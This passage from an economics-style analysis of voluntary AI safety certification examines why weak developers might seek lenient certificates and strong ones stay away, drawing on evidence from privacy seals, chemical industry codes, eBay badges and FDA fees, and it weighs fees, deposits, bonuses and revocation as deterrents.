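Haupt and colleagues provide another argument against reversal. In their model, producers choose from a range of certificates, and better producers can make high-quality goods more cheaply. They prove that better producers always choose certificates at least as strict as the ones worse producers choose. But the model assumes that the certifier measures quality exactly and that buyers know nothing about a producer except its certificate. Neither assumption would hold for a voluntary AI scheme with a lenient test and famous applicants.

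### Where unravelling fails

Unravelling depends on disclosure being free. If disclosure costs money, a seller stays silent whenever the cost exceeds what it would gain, so buyers can't assume that every silent seller has something to hide. When an application costs $1 million, a trusted developer has an innocent reason not to apply, since the certificate may be worth less than that to it. A small, safe developer may also stay out because it can't afford the assessment.

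The seller also has to know its own quality. The economist Ronald Dye showed that unravelling stops if some sellers have no information to disclose, as Asseyer and Weksler (2024) describe in *Certification Design with Common Values*. Sellers with bad news can then stay silent, and buyers may assume they have no information. Similarly, an AI developer that fails an assessment could be mistaken for one that never applied, unless the certifier publishes the names of its applicants.

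Grossman and Milgrom also assume that sellers can't lie. A lenient certifier's certificate is weaker evidence than a true statement about apples, because a weak developer has a 30% chance of being certified. Even when every statement is true, a buyer may be able to absorb only some of the facts. Milgrom finds that the salesman may then report only the most favourable ones. The buyer can protect herself by assuming that the rest are no better than the worst fact he reported. A developer with dozens of safety evaluations could choose its best results in the same way, and its customers would have to be just as suspicious of the results it left out.

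Asseyer and Weksler give a reason to prefer a less precise certificate. In their model, a profit-seeking certifier may charge so much for a very precise certificate that only some sellers buy it. The certifier can end up charging less for a coarser one, so more sellers get certified and buyers learn more overall. They point out that Energy Star, a simple label for energy efficiency, covers 96% of the US dishwasher market, while only about half of US municipal bonds have a much more detailed credit rating.

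This supports a lenient AI certificate less than it first appears to. Sellers in the model don't know their own quality when they decide whether to buy, so the certificate can't tempt weak sellers in particular to bluff. The coarser certificate also works by grouping poor results together while reporting good ones precisely, so it doesn't let poor products pass as good ones.

### Strong sellers who choose not to signal

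Even when disclosure is free, the best sellers may avoid it because it makes them look worse. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, call this countersignalling. In their example, an employer values job candidates of low, medium and high ability at 400, 700 and 900. High and medium candidates have good school grades, which they can mention for free. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who recommends every high candidate, half of the medium ones and none of the low ones.

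Suppose the employer expects only medium candidates to mention their grades. A medium candidate who does so is worth 700 to the employer. If she keeps quiet, she has an even chance of being taken for a high or a low candidate, which averages 650, so she mentions her grades. A high candidate is sure of a good recommendation, so he gets 900 by keeping quiet and would get only 700 by mentioning his grades. Low candidates would have to lie about their grades, and they don't if the expected penalty is at least 300.

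The result holds with some noise in the recommendations. If a quarter of high candidates get a bad one and a quarter of low candidates get a good one, a high candidate averages 712.5 by keeping quiet, still slightly more than 700. In laboratory experiments in 1995, Feltovich and colleagues found that people can learn to behave this way. Players began two games almost identically, but many high types gradually stopped signalling in the game that gave the other side extra information, while almost none did in the game without it.

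A famous AI developer could likewise signal its quality by not seeking certification if it expected independent researchers to praise its systems. Good but less famous developers would then hold certificates, while the best and the worst would not. This isn't a full reversal, in which weak developers certify and strong ones don't, because weak developers still don't apply. But if a lenient test made bluffing worthwhile, they would apply while the best developers stayed out.

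Raising the cost of a signal can lead the best candidates to use it again. Medium candidates gain only 50 from mentioning their grades, so they would stop if it cost them more than that. High candidates could then no longer set themselves apart by keeping quiet, and would have to mention their grades.

In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2018) reach a similar conclusion about higher standards. In their example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a free certificate confirms that a seller's quality is at least 0.4. The probability that buyers have heard good reports about a seller equals its quality. If nobody displays the certificate, buyers estimate a seller's quality at 2/3 if they have heard good reports and 1/3 if they haven't. A seller that only just meets the standard then gets an average estimate of 0.47, and better sellers get higher ones. If buyers think that any seller displaying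 the certificate has only just qualified, they estimate its quality at 0.4, so no seller displays it.

With a standard above 0.5, the certificate is worth displaying even when buyers are suspicious, so every seller that qualifies displays it. Adding a higher grade has the same effect. If sellers above 0.6 can get an A and those between 0.4 and 0.6 a B, all of them display their grades. This supports the tiered certificate that Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose, since a top tier would give the best developers a grade that ordinary ones couldn't get.

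A higher standard of quality is different from a stricter evidence bar. In Harbaugh and To's model, a seller below the standard never gets a certificate, so the model can't show how many weak sellers would apply. But a lenient evidence bar also reduces what buyers can learn from a certificate, which gives the best developers another reason not to want one.

Harbaugh and To found behaviour like this among economists with doctorates at universities in one US state. At universities with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 used a title such as "Dr" or "Professor" in their voicemail greetings, compared with 33 of 121 at less prestigious universities. Using a title is free, so cost does not explain the difference, but local custom could.

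### Restaurant grades in Arizona

Restaurants provide a better test because inspectors measure their hygiene whether or not they disclose it. In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona began to offer restaurants a grade from A to D. Before each unannounced inspection began, the manager had to decide whether to accept a grade, much as a developer applies for certification before it knows the result. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) could work out the grades of restaurants that declined one because the county published the detailed results of every inspection.

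Managers accepted a grade at 58% of inspections, far fewer than unravelling would predict. The acceptance rate was 66% for inspections that earned an A, 49% for those that earned a B and 30% for those that earned a C or D. As a result, As made up about 70% of published grades, compared with 49% of unpublished ones. Participants were better on average than non-participants, the opposite of reversal.

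Among restaurants with an A, however, the cleaner ones were less likely to publish their grade. At each restaurant's latest inspection, 60% of the cleaner ones had agreed to publish, compared with 67% of the others. The A restaurants with better past inspections and better reviews on Yelp, a consumer review site, were also less likely to publish. Bederson and colleagues think countersignalling is the best explanation. They consider other explanations, including that customers already knew which restaurants were clean, but doubt that this alone would produce the pattern.

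Luck played a large part in these grades. A restaurant that earned a B at one inspection had a 47% chance of an A at the next, compared with 73% for a restaurant that had just earned an A. The better restaurants were therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to get an A, a lower ratio than under the lenient bar in the AI example. There was still no reversal across the grades, perhaps because accepting a grade was free. When C is zero, a strong applicant stays out only if the certificate would bring it no benefit. The restaurants are therefore better evidence about free disclosure than about a certificate that costs $1 million to seek.

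## What happened in other voluntary certification schemes

Restaurants in Arizona could accept a grade for free, but website owners in the early 2000s had to pay for a privacy seal, as AI developers have to pay for a certificate.

### Privacy seals for websites

TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged up to $7,999 a year and let members show its seal on their sign-up and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with the seal to the other sites on an internet provider's list of about half a million popular ones. The comparison used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically and had Edelman on its advisory board. Its software installed the programs a site offered and scanned them for spyware. It also entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. Edelman ran the same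 comparison for BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. This looks like reversal, but a mild form, since nearly 95% of the certified sites were trustworthy and famous companies such as Microsoft and eBay also displayed the seal.

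Popular sites might be safer and also more likely to buy a seal, and businesses might differ from charities. Edelman therefore used a regression to compare sites with similar traffic and the same type of address, such as .com or .org. Certified sites still did worse. Sites with downloads and sign-up forms also have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, and they may be more likely to want a seal. When Edelman looked only at sites with these features, the estimated effect was about half as large as the original but still statistically significant.

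TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion. It wrote that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification, and that every certified site had first had to change its policies, practices or website. TRUSTe also said that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, and that TRUSTe's own public list had included one of the worst sites by mistake. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the list had also included six nearly identical sites from the same company. Even if all seven were among the 50 untrustworthy sites, removing them would leave 4.7% of certified sites untrustworthy, still nearly twice the rate among uncertified sites.

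The refusals may even make the selection problem look worse. If TRUSTe refused 12% of applicants, about 1,050 sites must have applied for 924 to pass. If all 126 refusals went to untrustworthy sites, then 176 applicants (17%) were untrustworthy, and 28% of those got the seal. If the refusals had nothing to do with trustworthiness, only 5.4% of applicants were untrustworthy, but 88% of those got the seal. So the better TRUSTe was at screening, the larger the share of untrustworthy applicants must have been. The compulsory changes also imply a larger share if they made any sites trustworthy, because those sites were untrustworthy when they applied.

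### Three reasons why members might look worse

A scheme's members can do poorly on an outside test because weak firms joined, because members slackened after joining, or because researchers tested something the scheme didn't certify. Suppose 10% of members fail the test, compared with 5% of non-members. The invented figures below show how the three explanations differ.

| Explanation | Members failing the outside test before they joined | Members failing it now | Members failing the scheme's own standard now |
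|---|---|---|---|
| Weak firms joined | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Members slackened | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| The scheme certified something else | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Edelman's main comparison supplies only the middle column, so it can't separate the three.

TRUSTe's standard differed greatly from what the test measured. TRUSTe required sites to disclose how they used personal data and to take part in its complaints process, but it didn't limit adware or the number of emails. One certified site, Maxmoolah, had a privacy policy that let it share addresses with other companies, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. Such a site might honestly meet TRUSTe's rules. Edelman argues that visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general, which makes the seal misleading without making the site a bluffer.

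At least one member broke TRUSTe's rules. After complaints in 2004, TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, although it had promised in its privacy policy not to. TRUSTe says it publicly ended the company's certification before the state sued.

Old membership lists offer some evidence of selection. None of the 28 sites that held the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 1.8% of members were by January 2000 and 3.4% by January 2006. (The 3.4% figure is below 5.4% because it covers all 1,554 members, including those outside the list of popular sites.) Edelman had no ratings from earlier years and applied each site's latest rating to its whole history, so the rise comes from changes in which sites were members. But a site that was sound when it joined and went bad later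 would count as untrustworthy from the start, so sites getting worse after they joined could still be part of the explanation.

Edelman suggests that visitors were slow to learn. Reputable companies had founded TRUSTe, partly to avoid government regulation, and their reputation made the seal valuable to the less reputable sites that came later. An AI certificate could likewise become valuable to less reputable developers if well-known developers are among the first to hold it.

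TRUSTe also gave members little reason to keep up their standards. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards, and its published reports show none that led to a required change, an on-site audit or a revocation. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised yearly reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. Most of the missed reviews came after Edelman's data, so they can't explain the 5.4%, but they show how a member could let its standards slip and keep the seal. AIUC-1's quarterly tests of AI agents should make this harder, if they actually take place.

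BBBOnLine charged nearly as much as TRUSTe, up to $7,000 a year, but required applicants to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaint record. Its staff also evaluated applicants in detail, whereas TRUSTe relied mostly on self-assessments. The contrast suggests that a stricter scheme can avoid reversal, but 287 sites are too few to establish this. A random group of that size would contain three or fewer untrustworthy sites about 7% of the time. Edelman's regressions show no significant difference for BBBOnLine, and in the one limited to sites with downloads or forms, the published coefficient associates its certification with lower trustworthiness.

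BBBOnLine, the stricter seal, also stayed small. It had a backlog of applications, reported only 631 certificates in total and eventually closed to new applicants. Edelman thinks it probably closed because it had so few participants.

### The chemical industry's code

Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry began in 1989, provides data on companies before and after they joined. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, required its members to take part in the programme.

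Members agreed to more than 100 management practices, such as running a programme to reduce waste. They chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. No outsider had to check these assessments, and in its first decade the association never expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Plants in the US had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government whether or not they took part in Responsible Care. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected of a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

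In 1990, companies were more likely to be members if they were dirtier than others in their branch or if their branch was dirtier. Being dirtier than its peers had a modest effect on a company's chance of membership. For an otherwise average company, the coefficients imply that being one standard deviation dirtier than its peers raised that chance from about 3% to 5%, while being one standard deviation larger raised it to about 9%.

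These members hadn't necessarily chosen Responsible Care, because the association dates back to 1872 and many had probably joined it for other reasons before the code existed. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test of selection because they knew the code came with membership. They too were dirtier than companies that stayed out, but the link was only about half as strong and barely significant. Companies that left in those years were also dirtier than non-members. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join and no exodus of clean ones. A scheme that anyone could pass did attract somewhat worse companies, but the worst ones did not come to dominate it in its first seven years.

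King and Lenox also asked business students which companies or brands they recognised, and found that better-known companies were more likely to be members. These companies were well known but not trusted. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and people rarely distinguished one company from another. The best-known companies had the most to lose from other companies' accidents. In a chapter on codes of this kind, Nash observes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public distrusts. A trusted AI developer might skip certification because its reputation is already good enough, but if the public came to blame AI developers as a group, the best-known ones would have a similar reason to take part.

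### Did members slacken?

After 1990, members of Responsible Care reduced their emissions, relative to similar plants, more slowly than non-members did. Membership may have led companies to slacken, or the companies that joined may have been on course to improve more slowly anyway. To separate these explanations, King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies. The estimated effect became larger but much less precise, because few companies joined or left during the study, and it was no longer statistically significant.

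A comparison with the years before the programme suggests that members didn't get worse. After 1990, non-members cut their total emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by only about 2 points. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and regulators may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. Membership would then have shielded companies from pressure. A legal benefit like the one in Connecticut's AI pilot could have the same effect on verified developers.

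Part of the gap may exist because members reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The code also covered emergency planning, transport and workers' safety, where members may have made progress that emissions data would not show.

The industry later tightened Responsible Care. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. From 2005, members had to get certification from an independent auditor. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

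Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that compulsory certification had no discernible effect on emissions, on average. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared changes at members' plants with those at other chemical plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant effect on accidents.

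The auditors in Gujarat measured factories' chimney emissions, and their honest reporting led factories to pollute less. Responsible Care's auditors certified a management system, which a company can run properly without cutting its emissions. ISO/IEC 42001 also certifies a management system, so a developer can meet it without making its AI safer. Neither study establishes who joined or left because of the audits. Vidovic and colleagues wanted to know how certification affected the plants that had it, so they treat selection as a source of error to remove from their estimate.

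### Expelling members

Auditors can't keep weak firms out if nothing happens to those that fail an audit. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarises Lenox and Nash's comparison of four trade association programmes, which used more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. In at least one programme, companies that polluted more were more likely to join, while in another, cleaner companies were. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the others did not.

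This fits the economic argument, because a weak firm that expects to be expelled gains less from joining. But the comparison covers only four programmes, which also differed in other ways, including the industries they served. If two of the four expelled members and two attracted cleaner companies, they would be the same two by chance one time in six. Lenox presents expulsion as a likely explanation, not a proven one.

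The direction of cause is also uncertain, because an association whose members are mostly clean may find it easier to expel the few that aren't. In an association of mostly dirty companies, members would be voting for penalties against themselves. AI certifiers that are independent of developers would have less of this conflict of interest, although they would still lose a customer's fees with every expulsion.

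Lenox also describes clean companies that stayed out of Responsible Care, some of which may have feared that joining would hurt their reputations. Its members were dirtier than average, and some Wall Street analysts thought they were managed too conservatively. Joining might therefore have made a small, clean and ambitious company look worse. For the same reason, careful AI developers could stay away from a certificate that careless ones already hold.

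### Schemes that attracted better companies

International management standards have a better record. ISO 14001 covers how an organisation manages its effects on the environment, and outside auditors decide whether the organisation qualifies. In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, Toffel (2006) studied thousands of American factories and found that those with better environmental performance were more likely to adopt the standard. Adopters then improved more than similar factories that did not adopt it.

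This is the opposite of adverse selection, even though ISO 14001, like Responsible Care, sets rules for management but doesn't limit emissions. An obvious difference between the two schemes is ISO 14001's audit. A well-run factory already has many of the records an auditor wants to see, so it can qualify more cheaply than a badly run one. If careful AI developers also keep better records, ISO/IEC 42001 could attract them without testing any AI systems. The null results from Responsible Care after 2005 don't contradict this, since they concern how audits affected companies that were mostly members already.

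The evidence on ISO 9001, a similar standard for managing quality, is also encouraging. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales and employment.

Those results measure commercial success, so they are weak evidence about whether the adopters' products were any better. Matching also can't account for every difference between adopters and other companies. A company that expects to grow has more reason to seek a certificate that large customers ask for, and it would probably have grown without one. Apparent improvement after joining can therefore result from the selection of companies with good prospects.

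### eBay raises its bar

A certifier considering a looser bar would learn more from a scheme that changed its own, as the online marketplace eBay did in September 2009. Until then, eBay had given a "Powerseller" badge to sellers with enough sales and at least 98% positive feedback. Its new "Top Rated Seller" badge also set limits on low ratings and buyer complaints, and the share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to about 4%.

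In *Raising the Bar*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) used eBay's internal records to study how the stricter badge rules affected the sellers who entered each of about 400 product categories. They tested whether newcomers changed more in categories where more sellers lost their badges. The share of badged sellers who fell short of the new rules ranged from under 10% in the least affected categories to as much as half in the most affected. A simple before-and-after comparison would also have picked up anything else that happened that autumn, because the rules changed in every category at once.

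The researchers needed a better measure of quality than the public feedback score, which was 100% for the typical seller because unhappy buyers often leave no feedback. They used the share of a newcomer's first-year sales that earned positive feedback, so a sale without feedback counted against the seller. They calculated this only for newcomers still selling in their second year.

Newcomers' quality rose most in the categories where the bar had risen most. For each additional ten percentage points of badged sellers who lost the badge, the quality measure rose by an extra 0.64 points in the first three months and 0.43 points in the second half of the year. On the first estimate, newcomers' quality would rise by about 2.6 points more in a category where half of badged sellers lost the badge than in one where a tenth did. The number of newcomers also rose at first, by 1.2% for every ten points,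 but this effect faded.

Newcomers might have been better because better sellers entered or because the same sellers tried harder. One way to check is to look at existing sellers, whose average quality did not change significantly. In the first three months, only those who had lost the badge and later regained it clearly improved. Hui and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement among newcomers probably came from better sellers entering. But by the second half of the year, sellers who had kept the badge throughout were also improving, so effort may have mattered more over time.

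The stricter badge may also have attracted more of the worst sellers. In Hui and colleagues' model, good and middling sellers both get a lenient badge, so buyers assume that any seller without one is bad. When the badge is stricter, middling sellers don't get it either, so buyers think better of unbadged sellers as a group. The best and worst sellers gain, while the middling ones lose.

Prices moved as the model predicts. Over three months, the prices of sellers who never had a badge rose by about 2.7% relative to the average for the same product. Prices rose by about 5.4% for sellers who kept the badge and fell slightly for those who lost it.

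The evidence that a higher bar attracts more very low-quality sellers is weaker than the evidence that it attracts more very good ones. Hui said in the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023) that it does both. In the 2019 draft, the estimates for the worst newcomers point that way but are not statistically significant. Only the top two deciles of newcomers show a clear change, in an analysis of the 228 categories with enough newcomers to compare, and that change is not significant when the analysis includes every category.

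eBay's change differs from an AI certifier's choice in several ways. Sellers don't apply for the badge, because eBay awards it automatically from their records. The study therefore measures who entered a category, not who sought a certificate, and 87% of the newcomers were already selling elsewhere on the site. The new badge also brought a 20% discount on some fees and a better position in search results, so its value rose along with the standard. And buyers on eBay find out whether the goods arrive as described, whereas chatbot customers seldom learn whether a system is safe.

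The study still shows that where a certifier sets its bar can affect sellers' decisions, even in a market where nobody needs a certificate to sell. A certifier that cut its test from 300 attempts to 100 would be lowering its bar, the opposite of eBay's change. If developers responded as eBay's sellers did, fewer of the best and more of the middling ones would enter.

The worst developers might respond differently from the worst sellers. In the eBay model, the worst sellers can't get a badge under either rule, so a lenient badge only makes them look worse by comparison. But a borderline weak developer has a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure, so a lenient test gives it a reason to apply.

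## Application fees, deposits and penalties

A certifier can keep a lenient bar and still discourage weak developers by making it more expensive to apply or to fail. The simplest way is to charge an application fee.

### The fee window

A fee F keeps a weak developer out if it is more than aR − C, the developer's average gain from applying when there is no fee. A strong developer still applies if F is less than bR − C. If the certificate is worth the same to both, a fee can always be set between these amounts, because b is higher than a.

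In the earlier example of a lenient bar (a = 30%, b = 98%), applying costs $1 million and the certificate is worth $5 million to a little-known developer. Any additional fee between $0.5 million and $3.9 million would therefore deter weak developers but not strong ones.

But a safe start-up with few customers might gain only $1.2 million from the certificate. It makes about $0.18 million on average by applying, so a fee above $0.5 million deters both it and the weak developer. No fee can exclude the weak developer and keep the start-up, because that would require bRs to be greater than aRw, which is also the condition that rules out reversal.

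Patents offer some evidence of what fees do. A 1982 law raised the cost of keeping a US patent for its full term from $239 to $3,200, according to Written Description (2015), a patent law blog. *Are patent fees effective at weeding out low quality patents* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2017) estimates that the increase weeded out about 10% of patents in the lowest-quality tenth. Most of the effect was at companies with more than 20 patents.

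The thirteenfold fee increase left about nine in ten of the worst patents in place. The study measured quality by signs of economic importance, such as how often later patents cited a patent and how many countries its owner sought protection in. A fee should discourage patents that are worth little to their owners. The study is weaker evidence that fees would deter developers of unsafe AI systems, because a certificate for such a system may be worth millions.

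### Deposits that only failures lose

A deposit that the certifier returns to everyone who passes works much better than a fee. The weak developer fails 70% of the time, so a deposit of $0.72 million costs it about $0.504 million on average, just enough to cancel its gain. The start-up fails only 2% of the time, so it loses about $0.014 million on average and still gains about $0.16 million by applying.

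The deposit must be more than (aR − C)/(1 − a) to deter a weak developer and less than (bR − C)/(1 − b) to keep a strong one. These limits are about $0.71 million for the weak developer and $8.8 million for the start-up, so the certifier doesn't need to set the deposit precisely.

Deposits can also discourage cheap retests. In the earlier example, each retest cost $10,000 and gave a weak developer a 5% chance of a certificate worth $1 million, for an average gain of $40,000. A $43,000 deposit on each retest would turn that gain into a small average loss.

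These results are calculated, not observed in a scheme that has tried deposits. One practical drawback of deposits is that applicants need the money up front. The start-up has to find $0.72 million on top of the $1 million it spends on applying, and it may struggle to borrow the deposit because a lender would be no better than the certifier at telling whether its system is safe. The certifier could exempt small developers from the deposit. That would be harmless in this example, because a weak start-up whose certificate is worth $1.2 million would lose $0.64 million on average by applying, even without a deposit. Only weak developers whose certificates are worth more than about $3.3 million need a further deterrent.

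Deposits also deter developers that are unsure whether their systems are strong. Without a deposit, the start-up applies if it is at least 78% sure that its system is strong. With a $0.72 million deposit, it has to be 88% sure. The same deposit is too small to deter a larger developer that thinks its system is 99% likely to be weak, because even a 1% chance of being strong makes applying worthwhile when the certificate is worth $5 million. To keep out developers that are 90% sure their systems are weak, the certifier would need a deposit of about $1.33 million, and the start-up would have to be 91% sure that its system is strong.

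To deter weak developers without also deterring strong ones, a deposit scheme also needs a test that distinguishes well between them. In the chatbot test with 100 attempts, the borderline weak system passes 37% of the time and the strong one 90%. With the same costs and values as before, deterring the weak developer takes a deposit of about $1.31 million. That deposit would cost the strong start-up about $0.12 million on average, more than the $0.09 million it would otherwise gain, so it doesn't apply. If an audit covers only management and both kinds of developer pass equally often, any deposit that deters a weak developer also deters a strong one with as much to gain.

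Finally, a certifier that keeps the deposits makes money by failing applicants. Somebody else should receive them.

### Paying developers to pass

The trusted developer in the example loses about $0.22 million on average by applying, even if the certifier charges nothing, so neither a fee nor a deposit can attract it.

A bonus of just over $0.22 million for passing would make up the difference. Weak developers would also receive it, but only 30% of the time, so their average gain from applying would rise by about $0.07 million. If the certifier instead gave all applicants $0.22 million each towards their costs, weak developers would gain the full amount.

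The bonus makes bluffing more attractive, so the certifier needs to require a larger deposit. The table shows each developer's average gain from applying, in thousands of dollars.

| | No charge | $550,000 fee | $720,000 deposit | $820,000 deposit and $240,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak developer | +500 | −50 | −4 | −2 |
| Strong, little-known developer | +3,900 | +3,350 | +3,886 | +4,119 |
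| Safe start-up | +176 | −374 | +162 | +395 |
| Strong, trusted developer | −216 | −766 | −230 | +3 |

Only the terms in the last column attract all three strong developers and deter the weak one. But the certifier must pay the bonus to every developer that passes, including those that would have applied anyway. In the earlier market of 100 developers, about 70 strong ones would pass, and their bonuses would cost about $17 million. The certifier might not have to pay for long, because unravelling could replace the bonus as an incentive to apply once most trusted developers had certificates.

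The FDA already gives companies a bonus for winning approval of certain drugs against tropical diseases, rare childhood diseases and public health threats. They receive a priority review voucher, which they can use to get a faster review of another drug (FDA, 2025). The voucher gives companies more reason to develop these drugs, but it also raises the potential reward for submitting one that doesn't work.

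### Penalties after certification

The certifier can also revoke certificates. Suppose a certificate lasts a year, its value builds up evenly, and the certifier retests the system every three months and revokes the certificate at the first failure. If a weak developer has an independent 30% chance of passing each test, it keeps its certificate for about 35% of the year on average. This reduces the certificate's value to the developer from $5 million to about $1.8 million, so the developer loses about $0.47 million on average by applying. The start-up keeps 97% of the value and still gains about $0.14 million, before paying for the extra tests.

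This works only if the certifier writes new tests and acts on failures. Edelman found a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in its first ten years, and saw little sign that its small staff could detect violations without outside complaints.

A penalty after an accident is harder to get right because, among weak developers, it applies only to those that passed. To deter the weak developer in the example, the expected penalty once it is certified has to exceed about $1.67 million. If its system has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, the penalty has to be about $17 million. If the start-up's system has a 1% chance, the same penalty costs it about $0.16 million on average, which is nearly all of its gain and over ten times what the deposit costs it. A small company might also go bankrupt before it paid $17 million, so the threat would deter it less.

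The penalty must also be one that uncertified developers don't face. Weak developers face ordinary liability for accidents with or without a certificate, so it doesn't deter them from applying. Connecticut's pilot does the opposite by helping verified developers in court.

Higher insurance premiums after an accident would work like a penalty paid in instalments, as long as only certified developers had to buy insurance. The insurer could pay victims even if the developer went bankrupt. But it would have to set the first premium before any accident. If it couldn't tell weak developers from strong ones and charged them all the same, the premium would act as a flat fee and could drive start-ups out of certification.

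### Published rejections

Publishing the names of developers that fail works like a deposit, except that they lose reputation instead of cash. The loss is greatest for developers that buyers trust. If all the trusted developers in the earlier market applied and one failed, buyers would lower their estimate of the chance that it is strong from 92% to about 25%, and the developer would lose about $6.7 million in profit. A strong developer in this group fails only 2% of the time, but the risk still lowers its expected profit by about $0.13 million. A certifier that publishes rejections may therefore need a larger bonus to attract trusted developers.

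Publishing results may make no difference for little-known developers. If nearly all of them apply, buyers already assume that any developer without a certificate has failed. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) similarly finds that forcing sellers to reveal their results changes nothing if unravelling already leads them to do so.

Publishing failures also can't keep every weak developer out by itself. If it did, buyers would know that any developer that failed was a strong one with bad luck. Failure would then no longer hurt a developer's reputation, so weak developers could apply without that risk.

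*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models sellers that don't know their own quality, decide whether to pay for a test and can choose what to reveal. Simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and a regulator could raise the standard to give buyers better information while reducing spending on tests. However, sellers in this model can't knowingly present a weak product as a good one, because they know no more about its quality than buyers do.

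### How certifiers earn their money

A certifier may not want to deter weak developers if they are its customers. Edelman points out that issuers of privacy seals depend on fees from the sites they certify, so in the short run they lose renewals and new applications when they tighten their rules.

A certifier has the most direct incentive to be lenient when it earns money only from approvals. In the earlier market, 25 strong little-known developers apply under the strict bar and receive about 22 or 23 certificates. Under the lenient bar, 25 weak developers also apply and the certifier issues about 32 certificates in total, so its income rises by 42%.

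A flat fee that applicants pay whatever the result removes a certifier's reason to pass a particular applicant, but the certifier still benefits from being known as lenient. In the same market, the lenient bar doubles the number of applications, which doubles the income of a certifier that charges for each one. The Gujarat reforms avoided this problem because plants could no longer choose their auditors.

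US regulators thought the way credit-rating agencies charged had contributed to the 2007–2009 financial crisis, and reformers proposed that the agencies charge flat fees in advance. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, prove that under certain conditions this restriction would not change a certifier's maximum profit or how much trade takes place. The certifier could make up for it by changing how much its certificates reveal.

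In a simple case of their model, half of all products are good, worth $10 million to buyers and $4 million to their owners, and the rest are worthless to everyone. A certifier that can charge by result identifies every product correctly and charges $6 million for a good grade and nothing for a bad one. It makes an average of $3 million per applicant. Owners of good products keep $4 million after the fee, which is what the product was worth to them unsold.

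If the certifier has to charge everyone a flat $3 million, no owner of a worthless product will pay for an accurate grade. So the certifier gives a good grade to every good product and to 43% of worthless ones. Buyers know this and pay $7 million for a product with a good grade. Owners of worthless products get $3 million on average, exactly the fee, so they are willing to apply. Owners of good products again keep $4 million, and the certifier again makes $3 million per applicant. The only difference is that 30% of the good grades now go to worthless products.

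Profits and trade are therefore the same, but the flat fee has made the certificate less accurate. Accuracy is the purpose of an AI safety certification scheme, and an inaccurate certificate may harm people who never bought the system. The fee structure is irrelevant only to the outcomes Pollrich and Strausz measure.

Their result also depends on strong assumptions. A single certifier can choose any rule for awarding certificates. Sellers know their quality exactly, and buyers understand the rule and assume that any uncertified product is of the worst kind. In the resulting equilibrium every seller applies, so the model does not cover strong developers that stay away. The certifier also keeps to its announced rule, so the model leaves out the usual worry about payment for approval, which is that a certifier will secretly pass more applicants than that rule allows.

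A regulator could limit the certifier's freedom to adjust its rule. If Connecticut accepts a verifier's targets and then enforces them, the verifier can't loosen them to suit its fees, and Pollrich and Strausz acknowledge that their result doesn't hold in that case. Celik and Strausz suggest minimum standards for testing because, in their model, a certifier with flat prices chooses to find out less than it could. They warn that stricter tests may discourage low-quality sellers from applying, which they count as a possible loss of information, but a safety certifier might welcome having fewer such applicants.

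### The FDA's user fees

For a drug application that needs clinical data, the fee for the 2027 financial year is $4,600,753, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Companies pay when they submit the application and get 75% back if the agency refuses to accept it for review. They get no refund if the drug is approved. A company whose drug fails the review can usually resubmit the application without paying again. The FDA therefore charges less for a second attempt, whereas a certifier worried about bluffing might charge more.

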